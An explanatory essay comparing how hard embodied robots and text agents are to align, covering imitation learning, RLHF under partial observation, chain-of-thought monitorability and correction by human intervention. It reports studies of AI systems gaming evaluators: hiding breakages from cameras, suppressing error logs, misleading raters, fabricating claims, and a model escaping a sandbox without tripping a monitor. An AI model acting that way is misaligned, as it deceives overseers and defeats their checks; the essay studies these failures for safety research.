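# Does Physical-World Feedback Make Embodied Agents Easier or Harder to Align than Text Agents?

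## What is being compared, and what are the two claims?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users want. Most of that work has dealt with language models, which produce words and code. AI systems now also drive cars and fold laundry, and researchers disagree about whether contact with the physical world makes these systems easier or harder to align.

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world, acts on it through motors, and senses the result. The robots of the company Physical Intelligence are an example. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, company co-founder Sergey Levine said the robots could fold laundry and would try to clean up the kitchen in an unfamiliar home.

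A text agent is an AI system that outputs words, code or software commands. For example, a coding assistant reads a request, writes a function, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

### How the two kinds of agent learn

Both kinds of agent run on a policy, the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. A coding assistant's policy turns a conversation and some files into the next piece of text. A robot's policy turns camera images, joint positions and usually an instruction into motor commands. In both cases, the observation captures only part of the state, which is how the world actually is. For example, a camera above a table doesn't show what is under the table.

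Imitation learning is one of the most widely used ways to build a robot policy. People steer a robot through a task many times by remote control, and training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions likely. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026), a robot-learning paper, writes the objective as maximising $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$ over the recorded demonstrations, where $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ a short run of actions and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The policy learns to copy what the demonstrators did, including their habits, and no term in the objective measures whether the task succeeded.

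Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. After each action the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a single number, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody tells the agent which actions to take, so it has to find them by trial and error. The reward may come only at the end of a long attempt, which makes it hard to work out which of several hundred actions led to it.

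Learning from human preferences supplies a reward for tasks where nobody can write one down. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This is a large part of how developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object that the raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, as when an expert approves a cake recipe without tasting the cake. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which come from the environment after the agent acts. They count a report from someone who ate the cake as a grounded reward.

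Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to generate robot actions directly. One popular method takes a model that already handles images and text, reassigns the least-used tokens in its vocabulary to represent movements, and continues training it on recordings of robots operated by remote control. Google DeepMind's current VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced in November, belongs to the same family of models. Such a robot therefore starts with much of what a text agent has learned.

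### The feedback loop

When either kind of agent learns by reinforcement, training goes round the same six steps.

| Step | Household robot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Motors move an arm | The model writes code or issues a command |
| Change in the world | Cloth, crockery and sometimes people move | Files and running programs change |
| Sensors | Cameras and touch sensors pick up part of the state, with noise | Program output comes back exactly, but only the part the agent asked for |
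| Evaluator | A person watching, a sensor rule, or a model that scores images | A person reading, a set of tests, or a model that scores text |
| Reward | A number | A number |
| Updated policy | Training changes the policy, and someone resets the room | Training changes the policy, and software restores a clean copy |

The two columns differ most in how the world changes, what the sensors pick up, and what it takes to start again. They differ much less in the evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever scores behaviour, and hardly at all in the reward. Even for a robot in a kitchen, somebody has to decide that a clear counter scores 1 and a cluttered one 0, and then build a device that can tell them apart. Textbook notation tends to hide this. In the formalism that Gammelli and colleagues use, the agent receives its reward "from the environment", which is mathematically convenient. Physical facts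 influence what a robot learns only to the extent that the sensors and the evaluator register them.

"Feedback" has a second meaning in robotics, and arguments about robots easily confuse the two. A robot senses and corrects its movements while it acts, whether or not it is learning. In the textbook's example of a small drone, the camera delivers about 30 frames a second and the flight controller adjusts the motors about 200 times a second. If a gust pushes the drone off its path, the controller pushes it back. This feedback is fast, plentiful and accurate, but it doesn't change the drone's destination. If the drone is heading to the wrong house, a good controller makes it more likely to get there. Alignment depends on the slower loop, in which an evaluator's verdict changes the policy.

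### Failures of competence and failures of alignment

Suppose a robot clearing a table drops a cup because its grip is weak. This is a competence failure, because the robot cannot do what people wanted. Now suppose a second robot, whose reward depends on the camera showing no broken crockery, breaks a cup and pushes the pieces under the sofa. Hiding the pieces is an alignment failure, because the robot competently pursues something else, in this case a tidy camera image. It can learn to do this without a plan or any notion of deceit, if attempts that left the pieces out of view scored well in training.

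The first robot needs more practice, more data or a better gripper. More practice makes the second robot worse, because each time it hides something without being caught, it earns a reward that reinforces the hiding. To fix this, somebody has to change the evaluator, for instance by adding a check under the sofa or counting the cups.

The same incident often fits both diagnoses. Crumbs under a rug may mean that the robot sweeps badly, or that it has learned which areas the camera doesn't cover. Moving the camera would help distinguish the two. If crumbs then turn up in the new blind spot, poor sweeping doesn't explain them.

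A similar distinction appears in *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper by Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking that launched the non-profit Physical AI Safety Institute. Published success rates for general-purpose robot models are around 80 to 90% in controlled benchmarks, so 10 to 20% of attempts fail even there. The white paper sets most of these failures aside, arguing that no one will buy a robot that fails so often, so developers must fix the problem to have a product. It focuses instead on a robot that does well in evaluations and then causes unexpected harm in use. The distinction matters for both claims because commercial pressure works best on failures that the customer can see.

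### The claim that embodiment makes alignment easier

This claim is mostly implicit in the way roboticists work. They let a policy try something, watch what goes wrong, and correct it. Levine comes closest to stating the reasoning. He told Patel that if a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the person who asked may never find out. If a robot botches folding a T-shirt, "it's pretty obvious", and the robot can try again and do better next time. Someone working alongside a robot also has good reason to help it succeed, and can do so with a few words such as "pick up the cup".

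Levine was explaining how robots might become more skilled once people use them, and he called the differences from language models small. He made an exception for driving, where mistakes do too much damage to be used for learning. His remarks therefore support a claim about competence on tasks where errors do little damage. He did not address whether this extends to alignment.

Silver and Sutton do address it briefly. They argue that when an agent learns from consequences, its designers can often correct a misaligned reward gradually, as people show concern. If an agent were maximising paperclip production, for example, people would object and the reward would be changed long before the factory used up the planet's resources. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. They also concede that perfect alignment is not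 guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods. Their argument is not really about bodies, though, since a health assistant that learns from a user's heart rate has a grounded reward without having any motors.

A more speculative version appears in *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. It proposes that a body keeps an intelligence local and its power to act manageable, because the intelligence can carry out its wishes only by using muscles and overcoming inertia. The essay is a self-described thought experiment and offers no evidence. Even if it were right, it would show that a body limits the damage a misaligned agent can do, not that a body makes the agent's aims easier to correct.

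The strongest version of the claim goes roughly as follows. A physical task leaves a result that people can inspect. A shirt is either folded or not, however confidently the agent describes it, so rewards that depend on such results are harder to earn by merely sounding right. Most household mistakes do little damage, and they happen slowly enough that the people nearby, who want them fixed, can notice and correct them. Wrong aims should therefore show up early, through minor mistakes.

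### The claim that embodiment makes alignment harder

This side has open advocates. The white paper's central argument is that a text agent pursuing a harmful outcome in the physical world usually has to persuade a person to act. Häon and Stocking cite a pending lawsuit in which Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit near Miami's airport to stage an accident with a truck. The truck never came, and he went home. A capable robot would not have needed a person to carry out the plan. They add that the alleged behaviour grew out of a long conversation, and that they know of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals unprompted. They also argue that training data and test sites cost far more in robotics than in text, and that chatbots' safety training may not carry over to robots.

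Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in the post that launched the research organisation Convergent Robotics, put more weight on irreversible consequences and the difficulty of defining "safe". Nobody can list all the safe movements for a robot in a kitchen with a child in it. A machine checking whether a movement was safe must first turn the scene into data, so mistakes in perception carry over into the check. Realistic tests are expensive, and staging some dangerous situations would be unethical. They also suggest that a robot with access to its own hardware might tamper with the equipment that produces its reward.

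In its strongest form, the argument that embodied agents are harder to align is that alignment by trial and error requires many trials and tolerable errors, but robots get few trials and some of their errors are too harmful to tolerate. The reward also depends on sensors that the agent can block, move or fool. A fault in the policy may stay hidden through every test that is practical to run, then appear for the first time in someone's home.

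These are forecasts rather than findings. Alt and colleagues describe much of their list as intuitions about a field without settled questions. Both documents also come from people who are setting up organisations to work on the problem, and Levine has a robotics company to build. Some of what they say is about neglect. The white paper counts more than $18.7 billion raised for physical AI and, as far as its authors know, almost nothing dedicated to its safety. That neglect might leave robots less well aligned than chatbots, but it doesn't show that they are harder to align.

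Much of the rest concerns how much harm an agent can do. A robot with a bad goal can do direct harm that a chatbot cannot, but its goal is not necessarily harder to correct. The potential for harm does make correction harder in one way, because when errors are very damaging, people have to limit the trials they would otherwise learn from.

As stated, the two claims hardly conflict and could both be right. Levine is talking about skill at tasks where mistakes have minor consequences, while the white paper is about rare harms from systems that appear to work.

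### Five properties to compare

The two kinds of agent also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Alt and colleagues count a system as physical AI if it has at least one physical actuator and acts with some autonomy, and they exclude systems that act through people. But a text agent with access to tools can send an email or place an order, and either may be as hard to undo as physical damage. Silver and Sutton describe a scientific agent that operates a telescope remotely or runs a robotic arm in a laboratory. A robot that practices only in a simulator learns under conditions much like those of a coding assistant. A body affects alignment by changing the feedback loop, and most of the argument depends on five properties of that loop.

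- Visibility of failures is the chance that a person or a sensor notices that something has gone wrong, and how soon. Levine's T-shirt argument rests on it.
- Faithfulness of the reward is how closely the score tracks what the designers wanted, especially once training has pushed hard on it. A camera that cannot see under the sofa gives an unfaithful reward even though the cup, the floor and the pieces are all perfectly real.
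- Quantity of feedback is the number of scored attempts an agent gets for a given amount of time and money. It also determines how often rare situations come up before people start to rely on the agent.
- Reversibility is whether anyone can put things back after a mistake and try again. In an irreversible state, no available action leads back to where the agent was.
- Generalisation of corrections is whether fixing one failure also fixes its relatives. A robot that people stop from leaving a knife at the edge of a counter might learn something about that counter, about knives, or about what can happen to children, and only the last of these would help when the object is a pan of hot oil.

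## Are a robot's failures easier to see than a text agent's?

In many household tasks, a robot's failures are easier to see than a text agent's. Someone who knows nothing about robots can tell immediately that one has knocked over a cup. But this advantage depends on the failure leaving visible evidence where someone is looking, and training can teach a robot to leave the evidence elsewhere.

### Failures that anyone can judge

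A person can teach a simulated robot a trick without knowing how to program it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a clumsier flip.

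Long texts are much harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question with two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. The readers had three minutes to choose the right answer. Even before the researchers trained the model to win approval, the readers were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code, misjudged 31% of programs.

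The time limits account for some of this, since the people who supplied the correct answers had as long as they liked. But real proofs and programs can take an expert days to check, and a text agent's errors often come with arguments for believing them, which a badly folded shirt does not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model inclined to agree with its user can produce confident, incorrect proofs, which people then have to do extra work to audit.

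Software can check some of a text agent's work by running a program against dozens of tests or verifying a formal proof line by line, even if no person understands the program or proof. Household robots mostly lack this kind of evaluator. Compared with a robot's failures, a text agent's are therefore hardest to see in work that these checks don't cover, such as advice, summaries and most long reports.

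### What a camera misses

Some physical failures look like success. A robot might wipe a chopping board that held raw chicken and leave it spotless but contaminated. It might assemble a chair that stands up today but has one bolt working loose. It might pull a cupboard door slightly too hard each time, doing no visible damage until the hinge fails after a year. A photograph taken at the end of the task would show nothing wrong in any of these cases. An overall success rate can similarly hide the fact that a robot keeps moving the wrong object. By the time someone falls ill or the chair collapses, it may be difficult to trace the harm to the robot.

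Text agents leave better records than robots. If someone suspects an error in code that an agent wrote last March, they can still read the code, but they can't go back and inspect a chopping board as a robot left it that month. This suggests that the two kinds of agent tend to be hard to evaluate for different reasons. Evidence about a text agent is usually available but difficult to judge, whereas evidence about a robot is usually easy to judge if someone collected it.

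### The result as it looks to the evaluator

Missing evidence makes scores noisier and, more seriously, can push an agent towards the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this for learning from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

An attempt is a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, and its true return is $G(\vec{s}) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$, where $R(s_t)$ is how much the evaluator values state $s_t$. The average true return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$. The evaluator prefers $\vec{s}$ to another attempt $\vec{s}'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}')))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better attempt. If the evaluator sees everything, enough comparisons reveal the difference in return between any two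 attempts, which is sufficient to find the best policy.

Now let the evaluator see only an observation, $O(\vec{s})$. The evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))$, which gives a probability to each attempt $\vec{s}'$ that might lie behind the observation. Preferences then follow the return as it looks to the evaluator:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid O(\vec{s}))\, G(\vec{s}')$$

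The training software still uses $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$, as if the evaluator had seen everything. It looks for the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$.

Suppose a robot clears glasses from a counter. The true value $G$ is +1 if it puts a glass away and −1 if it breaks the glass and sweeps the pieces out of view. In both cases the evaluator sees an empty counter and is 80% confident that the glass is in the cupboard, so it gives a score of $G_{\text{obs}}$ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the robot hid the pieces, this score is 1.6 too high, which Lang and colleagues call the overestimation error, $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$. If the robot put the glass away, the score is 0.4 too low, which is the underestimation error, $E^- = \max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$.

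Suppose also that even a careful robot breaks one glass in ten, and that pieces left in view score −1. Three possible policies then have these averages per glass:

| Policy | True return $J$ | Return as it looks $J_{\text{obs}}$ | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful and leave any pieces in view | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Be careful and hide any pieces | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
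| Break every glass and hide the pieces | −1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0 |

The robot that leaves its accidents in view gets the lowest score. The other two tie, so training on these scores wouldn't favor a robot that saves nine glasses in ten over one that smashes all of them. If smashing were slightly quicker, training could favor the robot that smashes them all.

Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation, regardless of intent, if its average overestimation error and its $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than those of some reference policy. The smashing robot meets both conditions when compared with the careful robot that hides nothing.

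Overjustification is wasting effort on looking good. A policy shows it when both its average underestimation error and its true return are lower than the reference policy's. If the robot holds each glass up to the camera before shelving it, the lost time reduces its true return from 1 to 0.8, leaving breakages aside. Its apparent return rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so training reinforces the display. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting on a needlessly detailed account of last week's work, leaving no time to plan what comes next.

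The main theorem concerns what happens when the two objectives come apart. Take a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ that does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal. Relative to $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, where the bars mark averages. Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ has to go up. Either the average overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification. (By the letter of the definitions the smashing robot shows both, because it does no good work for anyone to underestimate.)

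The result rests on fairly specific assumptions:

- A given state always produces the same observation, and the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons that follow the S-shaped curve.
- The evaluator doesn't know which policy produced an attempt. An ideal reasoner who did know could work out the policy's true average return without watching it at all.
- The agent influences observations only by changing the state. This leaves out a robot that simply tells its owner the glass is in the cupboard.
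- The agent has access to the whole state, which no real robot does. The incentive probably survives without this, since a robot can learn to push things under a sofa without any sensor there, so long as good scores follow.

The theorem is also conditional. If the policy that looks best really is best, it implies nothing.

This mathematics doesn't involve a body, and the paper's examples are about software. In one, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then the CUDA package, and it can add a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped that step, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, training favours the policy that hides errors. In small experiments with a simulated evaluator, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly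 exactly where the theory predicted.

A more suspicious evaluator therefore helps only under some conditions. In the glass example, hidden and visible breakages are both worth −1, so hiding a breakage scores higher than leaving it visible if the evaluator has any confidence that the glass is safe. If a hidden breakage were worth −2, because someone might step on the pieces, an empty counter would score $3p - 2$, where $p$ is the evaluator's confidence that the glass is safe. Hiding would then score higher only if $p$ were above one third.

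Another remedy is to specify in the training software what the evaluator cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where standard RLHF had failed, and it found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. But the evaluator's choices still reveal only the average value of an empty counter. An evaluator who valued a safe glass at 0.5 and a hidden breakage at +1 would also score it at 0.6. If the empty counter is all the evaluator ever sees of either outcome, no amount of feedback can distinguish the two sets of values, so someone has to look in the cupboard at least occasionally. The equivalent for a coding assistant is often just logging the suppressed errors, while a robot in a home needs another sensor or an inspection.

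### Agents that learned to look successful

The project behind the simulated backflip also had a physical version of this problem. People judged from video how well a simulated robot hand grasped an object. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

This was an alignment failure in a very simple system, which reliably did what the raters had rewarded. The raters had enough expertise, since anyone looking from the side would have seen the gap. The failure partly supports the optimistic claim, because better visibility easily solved the problem once somebody noticed it. But it occurred on a task that seems as easy to judge as any in robotics.

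With language models, raters more often have trouble understanding what they are judging. Wen and colleagues then trained their models with RLHF, using automatic stand-ins for human approval. Correctness barely changed, but human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After this training, readers misjudged between 48 and 59% of answers, and students misjudged 46% of programs. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the raters' own simple tests.

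There is good reason to be cautious about these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original code cut the passages very short during training. About 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, and the reward model never received the passage at all. When they re-ran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and other fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human ratings. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt the size of the original effect.

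In the faulty set-up, the evaluator could see the argument but almost none of the facts, which is close to an extreme case of what Lang and colleagues describe. This missing information cannot fully explain the reward hacking, because when Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the hacking did not return, even though accuracy fell back to near chance.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RLHS*, training chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When shoppers rated the conversation as soon as it ended, their satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when none on offer did. In a second version, shoppers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation. The chatbots became more truthful,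 and the value of their purchases rose above zero. Another language model played the shoppers and raters during training, but a separate study with people also favoured the second version.

This is fairly good evidence for the claim that embodiment makes alignment easier, or at least for the part about visible consequences. Raters give better feedback once they know how things turned out, and they can often see the results of a robot's work within seconds. But a rater who sees the chopping board's clean surface still hasn't seen the outcome that matters.

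Evaluators could also ask the agent about whatever they cannot see, which Lang and colleagues suggest exploring. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gives one reason not to rely on the answers. It trained models to persuade and then asked them which of their own claims were fabricated. As training continued, the models fabricated more and recognised fewer of the fabrications. The apparent deception was partly a competence failure, because the models were losing the ability to tell which claims they had fabricated. The same might happen to a household robot that people rewarded for reassuring reports.

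### Seeing what an agent does and seeing why

Text agents have had a separate advantage because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If a robot's chain of thought mentioned that the camera doesn't cover the floor under the sofa, people could tell that something was wrong without finding the broken glass. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

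Many vision-language-action models output only movements. When a robot running one reaches around a knife to pick up a cup, an observer can't tell whether it has learned to avoid knives or the cup was easier to reach from that side. The difference would matter the next time a knife was in the way.

The advantage of text agents is shrinking. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out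 any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this without instructions.

In another AISI test, the monitor saw only actions, which is also all that someone supervising a robot can see if the robot outputs only movements. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused in 64% of runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that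 needed the most complicated steps. The percentages don't carry over to robots, because hiding a physical action is a different problem from hiding a command, but the test shows that watching actions can become less effective as agents become more capable.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI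 still considered models' poor control over their reasoning good news.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in all three. It is still unclear whether it would work as well on the largest models.

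Some robot models now reason in words. Alpamayo, a family of driving models, describes the scene, justifies its next move, names the move and then outputs a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the explanations were related to the driving. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to a human driver's. Paths improved most reliably when the explanation had also improved. But they often improved when the explanation had not changed or had become worse, and in some cases when neither version's explanation fitted the scene.

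Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Suppose a car changes lanes and explains that a fallen tree is blocking the road. If the explanation is faithful, the car should drive straight when someone edits the tree out of the image. Likewise, replacing the words "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

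Robots have a small advantage here because their explanations can be compared with something outside the text. If a robot says it is turning right, for example, we can check whether its path turns right. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check whether the scene, the explanation and the path agree, then rewarded the policy for agreement. Faithfulness by this measure improved by 18% over training on path accuracy alone, and by 4% over the best existing method for matching words to actions. The policy also responded 1.6 times as well to rare, artificially edited scenes. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could give a perfectly consistent explanation for a path it chose in some other way. Training against such a critic could also teach the policy merely to sound consistent, because the critic is another evaluator with only partial information.

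A robot's written plan can also fail to match what happens for ordinary reasons. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. This includes cases where a robot writes "pick up the cup" and then drops it or picks up something else. These robots learn from demonstrations labelled with written plans, so a sensible plan may show only that the robot has learned what such plans usually look like.

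Robots may not keep reasoning in words. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several recent "latent" designs, in which the intermediate steps are internal numbers rather than sentences. One of them, Fast-ThinkAct, describes its plans as "verbalizable", meaning they can be put into words. Those words would need the same checks against the robot's movements as Alpamayo's explanations.

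## How well are visible failures corrected?

Noticing a failure helps only if someone can change the policy to prevent it from recurring. Showing a robot more examples of the task done properly, the natural first attempt, works less well than one might expect.

### Why good examples are not enough

A policy that learns by imitation has few examples of what to do in bad situations, because skilled demonstrators seldom get into them. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), which announced a VLA of that name, describes the usual result. The robot puts its gripper slightly in the wrong place, which makes the scene a little unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the robot is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. According to the company, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time.

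Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get, building on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (a mistake). Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, with $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ for the learner. If the learner departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

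$$C(\hat{\pi}) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the last term is 1,000, the same as if the policy got every step wrong. A policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time therefore has no useful guarantee. Physical Intelligence's arms take 50 commands a second, so they reach 1,000 steps in just 20 seconds.

The bound describes the worst case, but a simple example shows how failing to recover multiplies errors. In a 1,000-step task, a policy that slips once in 1,000 steps on average and never recovers from its first slip has a 63% chance of slipping, and it gets about 368 steps wrong on average. If it recovered immediately every time, the average would be 1.

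The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

The expert now supplies answers for the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The guarantee becomes

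$$C(\hat{\pi}) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states the learner reached during training, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If $\varepsilon_N$ is also 0.001 and each mistake takes one step to correct, the middle term falls from 1,000 to 1. If the expert needs ten steps, the term is 10. If the expert can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the term back up to 1,000. The method therefore works best for mistakes that people can correct. It also needs many rounds of practice, roughly in proportion to $uT$, and this version of the theorem assumes unlimited attempts in each round.

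Imitation is easier for text models than for embodied agents. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that when a model picks from a fixed set of tokens, compounding error grows at most polynomially with task length, and may not grow at all with the usual training objective for text. For continuous movements, the paper proves that the error can grow exponentially, even in a system where small disturbances die out on their own.

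In the proof, the learner sees demonstrations that fit two different physical systems. The expert's correction for a small deviation in one system would make the same deviation grow in the other. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, so whatever it learns will be wrong for one of them. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

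This result applies only to policies that respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe and that learn only from demonstrations. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that learn from sufficiently varied demonstrations, can avoid exponential error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses the result to motivate these two remedies, since changing the learning procedure alone cannot help. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method can avoid exponential error by watching an expert.

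Text agents that use tools probably have less of an advantage. Physical Intelligence contrasts robots with language models that produce a static output, but a coding assistant that runs commands for hours and reacts to the results can also reach a situation that its training data didn't cover.

### What an intervention teaches

In DAgger's original form, the expert has to say what they would have done, even when they aren't controlling the robot. Robot researchers often use a variant called human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, which is easier for people. An operator watches the robot, takes over by remote control when it goes wrong, corrects the problem and hands control back. The computer records the images, joint positions, actions and who was in control at each moment. Someone usually also records whether the attempt succeeded.

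Three recent projects use these records in different ways. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, the method used to train Physical Intelligence's model. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on a fleet of 16 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, used up to 96 robots. It started with HG-DAgger and then switched to FERT, a method that needs no corrective actions from people.

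| Method | Start of the intervention | Corrective action | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, as the 96-robot project used it | Shows which actions came from a person | The policy copies it | Only successful attempts enter the data |
| RECAP | Shows which actions came from a person | Training always marks it as good | Helps to decide which of the robot's own actions were good |
| Learning while Deploying | Carries no reward or penalty | Enters the data like any other action | Gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise |
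| FERT | None | None | Successes supply actions to copy, and failures determine which of them to practise most |

None of these methods uses the reason for an intervention. One operator may take over because the robot's grip is slipping, and another because a child has reached onto the table. In both cases, the record contains only a time, some movements and an outcome.

Rewarding outcomes can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' system, an attempt that a person rescues earns the same reward as one that needed no help. Training passes some of that credit back to earlier steps, so in principle a policy could learn that near misses are harmless. RLIF, an earlier method that Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *UniIntervene++*, instead gives a negative reward when an intervention starts. This discourages near misses, but a robot could also avoid the penalty by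 making mistakes the operator doesn't notice.

Researchers also throw away some corrections. The HG-DAgger stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience* leaves out the first moments after each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly. It also ignores the corrections in each training batch that the policy predicts worst, after the team found that 5 to 10% of samples had unusually large errors. The team acknowledges that a large error doesn't prove the person was wrong. This filter may be sensible for teaching a skill, but it is more worrying for alignment because the corrections a policy predicts worst may include the ones where the person wanted something quite different.

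### Practice on one task at a time

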